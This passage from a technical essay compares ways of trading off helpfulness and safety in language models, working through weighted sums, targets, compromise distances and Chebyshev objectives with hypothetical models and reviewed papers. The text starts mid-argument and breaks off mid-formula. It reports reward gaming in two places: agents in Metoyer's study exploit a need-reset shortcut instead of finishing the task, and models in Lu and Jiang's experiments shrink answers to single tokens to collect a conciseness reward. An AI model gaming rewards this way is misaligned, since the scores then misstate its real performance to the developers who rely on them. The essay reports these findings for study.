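Both methods constrain an expected value, so a mixture of models can satisfy the constraint. A company that requires an average safety score of 75 can send five-sixths of its requests to Birch and the rest to Cedar, instead of switching entirely to Cedar. Average safety is then exactly 75, and average helpfulness is 88.3. This avoids the sudden 10-point drop in helpfulness, but most requests still go to Birch, which misses the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues note that controlling only the average can also miss rare, severe failures.

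Other recent work applies stricter limits. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) constrains individual training examples and softens each limit with a slack variable, which is equivalent to the unwanted deviation in goal programming. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training, including those used only for exploration, to meet harmlessness limits that someone still has to choose.

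### Agents that meet aspirations without maximising

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) goes further than SITAlign, because its agent has no main reward to maximise. The agent takes a series of actions in an environment whose probabilities it knows, and each step changes several evaluation metrics. The user supplies an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of expected totals for these metrics. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. The shape of the set expresses the trade-offs, so the agent does not have to add the metrics together.

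The set must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The agent then works as follows:

1. It finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of metrics, whose expected totals surround an acceptable point. With two metrics these totals form a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the policies.
2. In each state, it picks one candidate action freely. It also picks one for each corner of the triangle, to pull the expected totals in that direction if necessary.
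3. It shifts the current aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what is achievable after each candidate action. Each action now has its own aspiration set.
4. It chooses probabilities for the actions so that the average of their sets lies inside the current one, and gives the free choice as much probability as it can.
5. After acting, it fits the chosen action's set to what is achievable from the new state and starts again from step 2.

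Every step keeps the aspiration achievable, so if the original set contains an achievable point and the agent has found suitable reference policies, the agent's expected totals will fall within that set. The proof assumes an accurate model of a finite environment in which no state recurs.

The guarantee covers only averages. No single model meets the earlier targets of 88 for helpfulness and 75 for safety, but an agent that sends each request to Ash or Cedar with equal probability meets both exactly on average. Mixing Birch and Cedar would be slightly more helpful and equally safe, but an agent that aims only to meet the targets has no reason to look for this improvement.

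Dima and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of safety. Maximising a wrong or incomplete objective may lead to extreme actions that nobody intended. Their agent can instead choose among adequate actions to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, or to avoid states from which it could make the environment very unpredictable. It could also choose among them at random, since a random action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. They advise against maximising these safety criteria too, because the criteria may also be wrong or incomplete.

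The argument is plausible for modest aspirations. A very ambitious aspiration leaves few adequate actions, and those may be the extreme ones the design is meant to avoid. The numerical tests measured how many attempts it took to find the reference policies in small random environments, and this number appeared to grow in proportion to the number of metrics. They didn't examine the problem with ambitious aspirations, and the claim that such agents behave more safely still rests largely on argument.

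### The case for targets, and its limits

The best evidence for targets comes from work on over-optimisation. Moskovitz et al. and Wang et al. both got better output by limiting or flattening rewards, although they used small models and mostly automatic evaluation. The SITAlign paper leaves open whether its method has the same benefit. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) has since applied thresholds to reasoning models, with a method that intervenes only when a step's safety score falls too low.

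Developers can also use targets to make commitments that outsiders can check. "At least 75% of harmful requests refused" is easier to audit than a weight of 1.6. But this advantage depends on the target's units. The public can't interpret a reward threshold of −12 until someone reports how many answers scoring above it are harmful.

The choice of cut-off is often arbitrary. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets its helpfulness threshold 70% of the way from the starting policy's average reward to that of a greedy policy. If the company applied the same rule to the range from Cedar's helpfulness to Ash's, the threshold would be 91.2 and only Ash would qualify. At 60%, which seems equally justified, the threshold would be 89.6, and Birch would also qualify and win on safety.

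Targets may also be out of reach. Goal programming then returns the closest alternative, but a strict constraint rules out every option, as a safety threshold above 80 would in the example. LARA's theory assumes that some policy meets the limit with some margin. If none does, its search for λ stops at the largest value the developer allowed, and that maximum sets the exchange rate. A learning agent may keep searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models an agent that compares its results with a satisfaction level, and finds that its exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high.

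Limiting a reward does not remove every incentive to game it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simple agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned a reward for finishing and a limited reward for relieving three artificial "needs". When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents could earn at most 0.75 without finishing, and finishing earned more in every layout checked, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better strategy. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset led every run to learn the task, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. A designer can set such a penalty only for a shortcut they already know about.

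## Compromise programming: what the choice of distance formula decides

A company that uses targets has to decide how high to set them, and a small change in a target can change which model it releases. Compromise programming avoids this decision by measuring each alternative's distance from the ideal point and picking the nearest one. Milan Zeleny made the central idea an axiom in 1973. As Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2023) word it in *Geometric compromise programming*, alternatives closer to the ideal are preferred to those further away.

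The axiom doesn't define "closer", and there is no obvious way to combine a shortfall of 4 points in helpfulness and 30 points in safety into a single distance. Yu used a family of distances, each identified by an exponent p, and the choice of p can matter as much as the choice of weights.

### The formula

Let dᵢ be an alternative's normalized shortfall from the ideal on criterion i, and wᵢ the weight of that criterion. The distance is

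Lₚ = [(w₁d₁)ᵖ + (w₂d₂)ᵖ + … + (wₙdₙ)ᵖ]^(1/p), with p at least 1.

The analyst multiplies each shortfall by its weight, raises the result to the power p, adds the terms and takes the p-th root. The root returns the total to the original units without changing which alternative is nearest, so Luque, Ruiz and colleagues omit it in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*. With p = 1 the formula adds the weighted shortfalls, and with p = 2 it gives the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest term increasingly determines the total, and with p infinite the distance equals the largest weighted shortfall, which is called the Chebyshev distance.

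Some analysts put the weight outside the power, as wᵢdᵢᵖ, which can change the winner. Suppose the ideal is (100, 100), the percentages are left as they are, p = 2, and helpfulness has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Ash is nearest if the weights are inside the power, where the squared helpfulness shortfall is multiplied by 4. Birch is nearest if they are outside, where it is multiplied by only 2. Reporting only "p = 2, helpfulness weighted double" therefore does not determine the result. Weights outside the power also lose their influence as p grows, because the p-th root of any fixed weight approaches 1. Luque and colleagues therefore give a separate formula for infinite p that puts the weights back.

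### One set of scores, three winners

With the same ideal and equal weights of 1, the distances are as follows.

| Model | Helpfulness shortfall | Safety shortfall | p = 1 | p = 2 | p infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 | 30 | **34** | 30.3 | 30 |
| Birch | 10 | 26 | 36 | **27.9** | 26 |
| Cedar | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28.3 | **20** |

Each model wins for some values of p, although the scores, the weights and the ideal stay the same. Ash wins for any p below about 1.29, Birch from there to about 2.2, and Cedar above that. The familiar value of 2 selects Birch but is close to the boundary with Cedar, so a company that used 2.5 would release Cedar instead.

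The parameter p is usually interpreted as setting how much a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. At p = 1 compensation is complete, so Ash's 30 missing points of safety count the same as 30 missing points spread over both criteria. When p is infinite there is no compensation, because only the worst shortfall counts. Helpfulness could fall from 96 to 70 without changing Ash's distance from the ideal point. At p = 2 a good score still helps to offset a bad one, but the worse the bad score, the more is needed to offset it.

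Salas-Molina and colleagues repeat a proposal by González-Pachón and Romero that p = 1 represents Bentham's principle of maximum efficiency and infinite p represents Rawls's concern for whoever is worst off. These moral interpretations suit Yu's original problem, in which each shortfall is one group member's regret. They suit a language model's scores less well, because each shortfall is in a quality such as helpfulness, which can't be treated unfairly.

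People often choose p for mathematical convenience. Lozano, Soltani and Dehnokhalaji, in *A compromise programming approach for target setting in DEA*, review earlier uses of the method for comparing the efficiency of organisations. Some analysts considered only p = 1 and p infinite, the two values that give linear programs when the constraints are linear. Others recommended p = 2 because it yields a single solution. These are good computational reasons, but they have no bearing on how much safety a company should give up for helpfulness.

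Analysts usually assume that the best decision lies between the p = 1 and p = ∞ solutions, a range called the compromise set. Here the set contains Ash, Birch and Cedar, so the assumption eliminates none of them. Salas-Molina and colleagues object that it also leaves out people who prefer extremes, such as a collector who would rather have one large collection of either stamps or coins than a middling collection of each. They represent such people by multiplying the shortfalls instead of adding them. The products are 120 for Ash, 260 for Birch and 400 for Cedar, so the lopsided Ash wins with the smallest. Multiplication favours balance instead when the analyst measures upwards from the anti-ideal point (80, 70) and looks for the largest product. Ash and Cedar then score 0, because each has the worst value on one criterion, and Birch wins with 40.

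### The exchange rate hidden in the formula

The formula also determines an exchange rate at each model, and a short calculation finds it. Suppose a model's safety shortfall d_S shrinks by a tiny amount. With equal weights, its term in the sum falls by that amount times p × d_S^(p−1). A tiny loss of helpfulness raises the other term in the same way, by p × d_H^(p−1) times the loss. The two changes cancel when the helpfulness lost per point of safety gained is

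(d_S / d_H)^(p−1).

Unequal weights multiply this rate by (w_S / w_H)ᵖ.

| Value of one safety point, in helpfulness points | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| p = 3 | 56 | 6.8 | 1 |
| p infinite | Unlimited | Unlimited | No single rate |

Cedar has no single rate in the last row because its two shortfalls are equal. Raising either score alone would leave the largest shortfall at 20, while lowering either would increase it.

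These rates explain the winners. Moving from Ash to Birch gives up 1.5 points of helpfulness for each point of safety gained. At p = 1, a point of safety is worth only 1 point of helpfulness, so Ash ranks higher. At p = 2, it is worth 7.5 points at Ash and still 2.6 at Birch, so Birch ranks higher. Moving on to Cedar gives up about 1.67 points of helpfulness per point of safety, while the value of a point of safety falls from 2.6 to 1 along the way, and Cedar ranks slightly below Birch.

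The rates hold only for small changes. Starting from Ash, one extra point of safety would justify giving up about 4.7 points of helpfulness, not 7.5, because each further point of helpfulness lost adds more to the distance from the ideal than the one before.

A decision maker can use the rates to check whether a formula matches what they believe. Yu and Leitmann discuss someone who knows only that one criterion is worth between one and three times as much as another, which is useful information but may not be enough to identify a single best option. A compromise formula replaces that range with an exact rate at every point. Yu and Leitmann thought this might be too strong an assumption, and compared it to cutting off the feet to fit a pair of shoes. The example supports their concern, because a company that values a point of safety at between one and three points of helpfulness should not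 accept a rate of 7.5 at Ash.

A rate that changes with the scores can still be reasonable. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a language-model interface that helps people search for solutions to planning problems, and tests it with simulated users. Some of these users' preferences followed a weighted sum, and others were based on squared distance from an ideal. With squared distance, a small improvement is worth twice the criterion's weight times its shortfall. The paper justifies this with the common assumption that an improvement matters more when performance is poor.

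On problems with two objectives, the interface found the best available solution in 15 of 30 runs when the user's hidden preferences were a weighted sum, but in only 9 of 30 when they were squared distances. A reference point method did better with squared distances, finding the best solution in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 7 of 30 for the weighted sum. The runs used only five problems, so the exact counts mean little, but the results suggest that a search method can work better with one distance formula than with another.

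### How the choice moves as p rises

Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, studied how the solution depends on p. Under suitable conditions, it changes continuously with p. With two criteria, raising p also lowers the total score and reduces the largest shortfall, so the choice of p sets the trade-off between them.

Ash, Birch and Cedar follow this pattern. As the winner changes from Ash to Birch to Cedar, the total score falls from 166 to 164 to 160 and the largest shortfall falls from 30 to 26 to 20. However, the choice jumps at exponents of 1.29 and 2.2, because it can change gradually only if the options form a continuous range with no dents in its outer edge, and three separate models leave gaps.

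Freimer and Yu also built an example to show that the pattern is almost impossible to extend beyond two criteria. Suppose, for example, that one model has shortfalls of 9, 9 and 0 on three criteria, and another has 10, 5 and 5. At p = 1 the first model ranks higher, because its shortfalls total 18 against 20. At p = 2 the second ranks higher, because its squared shortfalls total 150 against 162. With p infinite the first ranks higher again, because its largest shortfall is 9 against 10. Raising p from 2 to infinity therefore improves both the total and the largest shortfall, so p no longer has a clear meaning.

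Blasco Contreras, Cuchillo Ibáñez and colleagues (1999), in *On the monotonicity of the compromise set in multicriteria problems*, extended the results to more criteria under a condition they consider reasonable in economics. They had in mind a convex set of possible outputs bounded by a smooth production frontier. A short list of AI models has no such frontier, so a developer with several criteria should calculate the winner for several values of p instead of assuming a higher p always means more balance.

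### At p = 1, the ideal disappears

When p is 1, the distance for the three models is

(100 − helpfulness) + (100 − safety) = 200 − (helpfulness + safety).

The 200 is the same for every model, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the scores. Lozano and colleagues make the same simplification and get a standard model with no ideal point. If the weights and scales are fixed and no score exceeds the ideal, compromise programming with p = 1 is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum.

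Moving the ideal therefore doesn't change the ranking at p = 1. If the company measures from (96, 80), the best scores on its list, each distance drops by 24 and Ash still wins. The ideal matters at higher values of p. With p infinite, Birch now wins instead of Cedar, because the largest shortfalls from (96, 80) are 10 for Ash, 6 for Birch and 16 for Cedar. Birch also wins at p = 2. Range normalization can make the ideal matter even at p = 1, because it divides each shortfall by the gap between the best and worst scores.

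Users who ask for balance may get a weighted sum without realising what it does. In one conversation, ParetoChat responded to a request to balance cost and delivery time equally by giving each a weight of 50% in a weighted sum. Equal weights at p = 1 favour the option with the best total, even if it does well on one objective and badly on the other.

The reference point also has to be better than every available option on every criterion. Luque and colleagues show that when an analyst replaces the ideal with a reference point that some options exceed on some criteria, the distance can favour a worse option. With a reference point of (0.9, 0.8), an option at (0.2, 0.81) has a p = 1 distance of 0.71. An option at (0.3, 0.95) is better on both criteria, but its distance is 0.75 because its surplus counts against it, as it can in goal programming. Luque and colleagues propose counting only shortfalls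 when no option can reach the reference point, and maximising a measure of the surpluses when one can.

### Options that no weighted sum can find

Some non-dominated alternatives cannot win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose Birch answered 89% of benign requests well instead of 90%. No model would dominate it. Let a point of safety be worth λ points of helpfulness. Birch beats Ash only if λ is above 1.75, since it gives up 7 points of helpfulness for 4 of safety. But Cedar beats Birch whenever λ is above 1.5, since it gives up 9 points of helpfulness for 6 of safety, so no value of λ makes Birch the winner.

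On a graph of helpfulness against safety, this weaker Birch lies slightly inside the straight line from Ash to Cedar, in a dent in the Pareto front. Points with equal weighted sums also form a straight line. If the analyst slides such a line in from the ideal, it always touches Ash or Cedar before Birch.

Points at equal Chebyshev distance form a right-angled corner, which fits into the dent. With a weight of 2 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, the largest weighted shortfalls from (100, 100) are 30 for Ash, 26 for Birch and 40 for Cedar, so Birch wins. Birch also wins with any other helpfulness weight between 1.3 and about 2.7.

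*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) states that this works for every non-dominated option, as long as the reference point is in the right place. Birch's shortfalls are now 11 and 26, so weights of 1/11 and 1/26 turn both into 1. A closer option would need weighted shortfalls below 1 on both criteria, so it would dominate Birch.

Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*, credit the weighted Chebyshev form to a 1976 paper by V. Joseph Bowman. Steuer and Choo (1983), in *An interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure for multiple objective programming*, turned it into a practical method that varies the weights to show a decision maker a sample of non-dominated options. Finite values of p above 1 can also select an option in a dent. At p = 2 with equal weights, the weaker Birch beats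 Cedar, with a distance of 28.2 against 28.3. But for any finite p, a dent can be so deep that no weights will select some option in it.

The effect can be drastic when the whole front curves inwards. *SURF* (2026) tried evenly spaced weights on two such fronts. The weighted sum found only the two end points of each, while Chebyshev distance found 16 different points. According to *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), someone adjusting the weights sees the solution stay at one end and then switch to the other.

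Inward-curving fronts also occur in real problems. Levy and colleagues used a generative AI model to look for crystals with both a high bandgap and a high dielectric constant. These two electrical properties tend to be roughly inversely proportional, so the front curves inwards. A weighted sum would favour crystals that are high in one property and low in the other.

However, missing an option in a dent is not always a loss. If only average scores matter, a mixture of 60% Ash and 40% Cedar averages 89.6 for helpfulness and 74 for safety, which beats Birch's 89 for helpfulness and matches its 74 for safety. Birch is worth finding only if the company has to release a single model, or if it cares about the results of individual requests as well as the averages.

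Some problems have very few points on their front. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev distance to improve agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. On one coding benchmark, early rounds produced only two non-dominated harnesses, and by the last round one harness was best on both objectives. The paper acknowledges that reaching every part of a front matters only when the objectives conflict. It still used the formula, to reject new versions that improved one objective by worsening the other.

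### Breaking ties at infinite p

Chebyshev distance depends only on the largest shortfall, so it can stay the same when a model improves. Suppose the developer raises Cedar's helpfulness from 80 to 85 and leaves its safety at 80. The shortfalls change from (20, 20) to (15, 20), but the largest is still 20. The old and new versions tie for first place, and a program may return the old one even though the new one dominates it.

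The old Cedar is only weakly dominated: some option is at least as good on every criterion, but none is better on all of them. Every finite p excludes such options if the weights are positive. Luque and colleagues note that when p is infinite, their exclusion is guaranteed only if the solution is unique.

The standard repair is the augmented Chebyshev distance, which adds a small multiple of the sum:

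largest weighted shortfall + ε × (sum of weighted shortfalls),

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the old Cedar scores 20.40 and the new one 20.35, so the new one wins. The formula resembles extended goal programming, but here the sum is meant only to break ties.

The added sum also limits the exchange rate. At Ash, a point of safety reduces the augmented distance by 1 + ε, while a point of helpfulness reduces it by ε. With ε = 0.01, a point of safety is worth 101 points of helpfulness instead of an unlimited number. This limit makes almost no difference on a scale that stops at 100.

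A large ε makes the method behave more like a weighted sum. With a weight of 2 on helpfulness, the weaker Birch loses to Ash once ε exceeds 0.4. Lozano and colleagues avoid choosing ε by first minimising the largest shortfall, then using the p = 2 distance to break ties. The new Cedar also wins under this method, with a distance of 25 against 28.3.

### Choosing a filter's threshold

Two standard rules for setting a classifier's threshold differ in this way. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a language model that gives each request a risk score and blocks those scoring above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful requests the filter catches against the share of harmless requests it blocks, at every threshold. A perfect filter would catch all harmful requests and block no harmless ones,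 which would place it in the top left corner of the plot.

*Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) lists both rules among the best-known methods for separating the sick from the healthy in diagnostic medicine. One rule picks the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is the share of harmful cases caught plus the share of harmless cases let through, minus 1. The other picks the point on the curve nearest to the perfect corner. In compromise programming, the Youden rule is the p = 1 formula with equal weights, and the nearest-corner rule is the p = 2 formula.

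Perkins and Schisterman pointed out in 2006 that the two rules can disagree. Suppose three thresholds give the filter the same pairs of scores as Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| Threshold | Harmless requests let through | Harmful requests caught | Youden's index | Distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 96% | 70% | **0.66** | 0.303 |
| Middle | 90% | 74% | 0.64 | **0.279** |
| Strict | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.283 |

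Youden's index selects the lenient threshold, and the nearest-corner rule selects the middle one. When the two thresholds differ, the nearest-corner threshold always has the higher sum of the two error rates, because Youden's index selects the threshold that minimises that sum.

Neither rule accounts for how common harmful requests are. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops 4 more harmful requests and blocks 594 more harmless ones. The move is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through is at least 149 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The company may well believe that, but it would be better to decide this directly than by squaring the error rates.

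## Distance and worst-case objectives in training language models

A company choosing among finished models can calculate each model's distance from the ideal point and compare them. During training the finished models don't exist yet, so the developer has to build the distance formula into the objective that the algorithm maximises. The usual objective is a weighted sum of rewards, which can favour a model that is very helpful but not very safe. Some researchers have therefore tried objectives that give more influence to whichever reward is lowest.

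### Averages that favour the lowest reward

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine rewards with the formula

r = (α₁r₁ᵖ + α₂r₂ᵖ + … + αₘrₘᵖ)^(1/p), with p at most 1,

where the weights α add up to 1 and no reward is negative. The formula comes from social choice theory, in which a few axioms such as symmetry and monotonicity lead to this family of averages.

This formula resembles the compromise programming distance, but it applies the exponent p to rewards instead of shortfalls. Lowering p from 1 to minus infinity gives more influence to the smallest reward, whereas in compromise programming, raising p from 1 to infinity gives more influence to the largest shortfall. At p = 1 both formulas amount to a weighted sum. With equal weights, the results for the three models are as follows.

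| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = −1 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | **83** | **82.5** | 81.0 | 70 |
| Birch | 82 | 81.8 | **81.2** | 74 |
| Cedar | 80 | 80 | 80 | **80** |

Ash wins when p is above about −0.6, Birch when p is between about −4.3 and −0.6, and Cedar when p is lower. Most of Xiong and Singh's experiments used p = 0.5, which still selects Ash here, even though it sounds like a clear move towards balance.

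The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the company counts both scores from 60 instead of 0, Ash has 36 and 10, Birch has 30 and 14, and p = 0.5 now selects Birch. The same shift would not change which one a weighted sum selects. This is a difficulty for language models because their learned rewards have no natural zero. Xiong and Singh's theory fixes the starting point by assuming a baseline policy whose average reward is a known constant, and whoever picks that constant also influences the trade-off.

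### Distance to a target set

A developer who already has one model trained on each reward can get the best model for a weighted sum of the rewards without further training. The developer raises each model's probability for an answer to the power of its reward's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales. MOD, the comparison method in the SITAlign paper, relies on this shortcut. The shortcut fails for any other p, and training a new model for every choice of p and α takes a lot of compute. Xiong and Singh get around this by restating the problem in terms of distance.

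Their target set contains every combination of average rewards for which the formula gives at least c, a level that the developer chooses. The method looks for the model whose average rewards, after a penalty for departing from the original model, are closest to this set in ordinary straight-line distance. It works in rounds:

1. Find the best model for the current weights, which are equal at the start.
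2. Measure its average rewards, and average them with those from earlier rounds.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set, a step called projection. The direction from the current averages to that point gives the weights for the next round.
4. After the last round, return a mixture of all the models found.

Each round is therefore a weighted-sum problem, so the shortcut works. Suppose the target set requires both scores to reach 100. Equal weights select Ash, which falls short by 4 and 30, so the next weights are in the ratio 4 to 30 and select Cedar. The average of Ash and Cedar is (88, 75), and using its shortfalls of 12 and 25 as weights selects Cedar again. The average is now about (85.3, 76.7), and its shortfalls of 14.7 and 23.3 select Birch. With more rounds, the mixture settles at about 59% Birch and 41% Cedar.

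At p = 1 the edge of the target set is a straight line, so the direction never changes and the method reduces to the usual weighted sum, provided c is high enough. At p = −∞ the set requires every reward to reach c, and the weights α have no effect. Xiong and Singh prove that if c is close to the best worst-case reward any model can achieve, their method comes close to achieving it. With m rewards, its loss is at most (√m + 1) times the error in c.

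But when c is much too high, the method no longer protects the lowest reward. The best worst-case score in the example is Cedar's 80, but the mixture that came from aiming at 100 averages only 76.5 for safety. This happens because the straight-line distance to an unreachable corner is the compromise programming distance with p = 2, not the Chebyshev distance. The level c therefore affects both how ambitious the target is and how much of the lowest reward the method will give up.

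The target set also applies to average rewards, not to the rewards of individual answers. If half of a model's answers score 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, and the other half score the reverse, both averages are 0.5, even though every answer fails completely on one criterion. Wang and colleagues transform the rewards of each answer separately, so their method would penalise such a model.

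Xiong and Singh fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters and trained separate versions for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They ran seven rounds and estimated the average rewards from 100 samples. With p = 0.5, they compared their method with MOD, direct maximisation of the formula, and rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of the single-reward models. Their method ended closest to the target set for nine of ten combinations of rewards and weights. The gaps were mostly large for harmlessness and helpfulness. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, their method's distance was 0.067, compared with 0.707 for the next best method. For harmlessness and humour, three of the five results were within 0.01 of MOD's.

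MOD and rewarded soups are not designed to minimise this distance, so the comparison shows that the new method does what its designers intended, but it does not show that people would prefer its answers. Direct maximisation usually did worst. Xiong and Singh suggest this is because it had to treat negative rewards as zero, which removes the incentive to improve them.

The evidence for p = −∞ is mixed. The paper compared the new method with max-min RLHF, which trains directly on the lowest reward, and counted the model with the higher minimum reward as better. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method scored higher on both rewards. For harmlessness and humour, it scored 1.097 and 1.297, while max-min RLHF scored 1.530 and 1.146, so max-min RLHF did better by the paper's own criterion. Max-min RLHF was also closer to the target set, which required 1.5 on both rewards. Its distance was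 about 0.35, compared with 0.45 for the new method.

Xiong and Singh also address the problem for which Yu invented compromise solutions, which is how to choose for a group whose members want different things. Each group of users has its own weights, exponent and level c, which together define its target set. The developer can aim for the region where all the sets overlap, or minimise a combination of the distances to each. In tests of the first option with two groups, the method came closer to the target than a variant of max-min RLHF in seven of ten cases.

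### Reaching a point and choosing it

A weighted sum can miss options that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, whereas Chebyshev distance can find them. This difference may not matter for language models. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a single model that takes the weights as an input, so each user can set their own. The weights enter a small set of added parameters in every layer, and training draws new weights at random for each batch. Zhong and colleagues prove that this method can recover the whole Pareto front with either a weighted sum or Chebyshev distance.

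The proof for the weighted sum uses mixtures of models. Given any two models, a third can flip a coin for each request and answer as one or the other, so its average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs. The front therefore has no dents, and every point on it is best for some set of weights. This still holds with the KL penalty, because a mixture is at least as close to the original model as its components are on average. The proof for Chebyshev distance uses a 1983 result that applies even to fronts with dents.

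The theorem assumes that the model can represent every possible distribution of answers and that training reaches the exact maximum for every set of weights. Zhong and colleagues call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a finite network that adapts through a few added parameters. However, the fronts they measured looked free of dents.

Even if the theorem holds exactly and some weights lead to each point, the same weights can lead to different points under the two formulas. With equal weights and an ideal of (100, 100), the weighted sum selects Ash and Chebyshev distance selects Cedar, even when mixtures are allowed. A user who sets both sliders to 50% would get one end of the front or the other, depending on a formula they never see.

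Equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps along the front either. If the company tries safety weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with the rest on helpfulness, a weighted sum selects Ash at the first six settings and Cedar at the last four. Birch appears only at 0.6, where it ties with Ash. *SURF* corrects for this unevenness by measuring the distances between neighbouring results and choosing new weights that space the results evenly.

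In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, choosing between the weighted sum and Chebyshev distance made little difference to the overall quality of the front. They trained the models with direct preference optimization, which uses people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the resulting set of models matches or beats. On one base model, the weighted sum scored 0.322, rewarded soups 0.319 and Chebyshev distance 0.317. On another, the weighted sum scored 0.337, Chebyshev distance 0.334 and rewarded soups 0.318.

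Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, chose Chebyshev distance to reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front, which a weighted sum cannot reach. Their system combines small add-on modules, each suited to particular weights, and trains a router to choose among them for each input. The router's training algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the reward that is currently worst relative to a reference point, then takes an ordinary training step on the resulting weighted sum. Li and colleagues describe the fronts they obtained as smooth and convex. A weighted sum could also have reached every point on such fronts, so the better reason to use Chebyshev distance would be that users prefer the points it selects.

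### Smoothing the worst case

Chebyshev distance is awkward to train on, because the algorithm works only on the reward with the largest weighted shortfall and switches abruptly when another takes its place. Smooth Chebyshev scalarization, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the maximum with

μ log(exp(w₁d₁/μ) + exp(w₂d₂/μ) + … + exp(wₘdₘ/μ)),

where d is a shortfall, w is a weight and μ is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. The exponential makes the largest term dominate, but the others still count a little. The result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most μ log m.

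With equal weights of 1, a point of safety is worth exp((d_S − d_H)/μ) points of helpfulness. Birch falls short of (100, 100) by 10 on helpfulness and 26 on safety, so for Birch a point of safety is worth about 25 points of helpfulness when μ is 5 and about 2.2 when μ is 20. The amount of smoothing therefore changes the trade-off between the two values and can change which candidate ranks first.

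| Model | μ = 5 | μ = 20 | μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30.0 | 34.8 | **87.2** |
| Birch | 26.2 | **33.4** | 87.6 |
| Cedar | **23.5** | 33.9 | 89.3 |

With a small μ the formula behaves like Chebyshev distance, and with a large μ it behaves like a sum. μ therefore controls the same tradeoff as the exponent p, though a developer might treat it as a technical setting for stable training. Its effect also depends on the units, since μ = 5 is light smoothing for percentages and very heavy smoothing for rewards between 0 and 1.

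### When training misses the intended trade-off

These formulas rank the models that training could produce, but training may not find the highest-ranked one. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested how often some rewards rise during training while others fall, which they call cross-objective interference. They compared nine algorithms. Five, including a weighted sum, a Lagrangian method and smooth Chebyshev scalarization, combine the rewards. The other four combine the gradients, which are the directions in which each reward would push the model's parameters.

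The main experiments used three rewards to train models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. A response received an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct final answer, a clarity reward of 1 for visible steps, and a conciseness reward of 1 for being shorter than the average of all training responses so far. Lu and Jiang counted interference when one reward fell from its peak by more than both the noise and 15% of its range while another reward improved.

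They ran the nine algorithms and a new one of their own on three small models, for 30 runs in all. Interference occurred in 19 runs, and accuracy was always the reward that suffered. Eighteen of those runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum caused interference. Results were similar with a different training algorithm, GRPO, where interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, all but one on the Qwen2.5 models.

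Larger models showed the same split. Accuracy fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 at the start to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

One of the small Qwen2.5 models reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone, against 0.359 when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 in the first case and by 0.141 in the second, so training instability explains less than half of the second decline. The conciseness reward may explain some of the rest. It compares each response with a running average, so a model can keep earning it by writing ever shorter responses. The average length fell from 989 tokens to 113 in the equal-weight runs.

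Smooth Chebyshev scalarization did not reliably protect the lowest reward. On the same Qwen2.5 model, its final accuracy of 0.44 was among the best, but its responses were several times longer than those of most other methods. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it collapsed to single-token responses. These scored 1.0 for conciseness, 0.24 for instruction following and 0 for helpfulness, measured by a simple word count. A weighted sum scored 0.90, 0.69 and 0.72. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on each reward, the weighted sum's result is much closer to the ideal in Chebyshev distance, so Chebyshev training failed to find a model that scored better on its own objective.

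Lu and Jiang's main theoretical result concerns one small training step. Such a step makes an answer more likely the higher its combined score s. To a first approximation, the average of reward m then changes by

η × Cov(rₘ, s),

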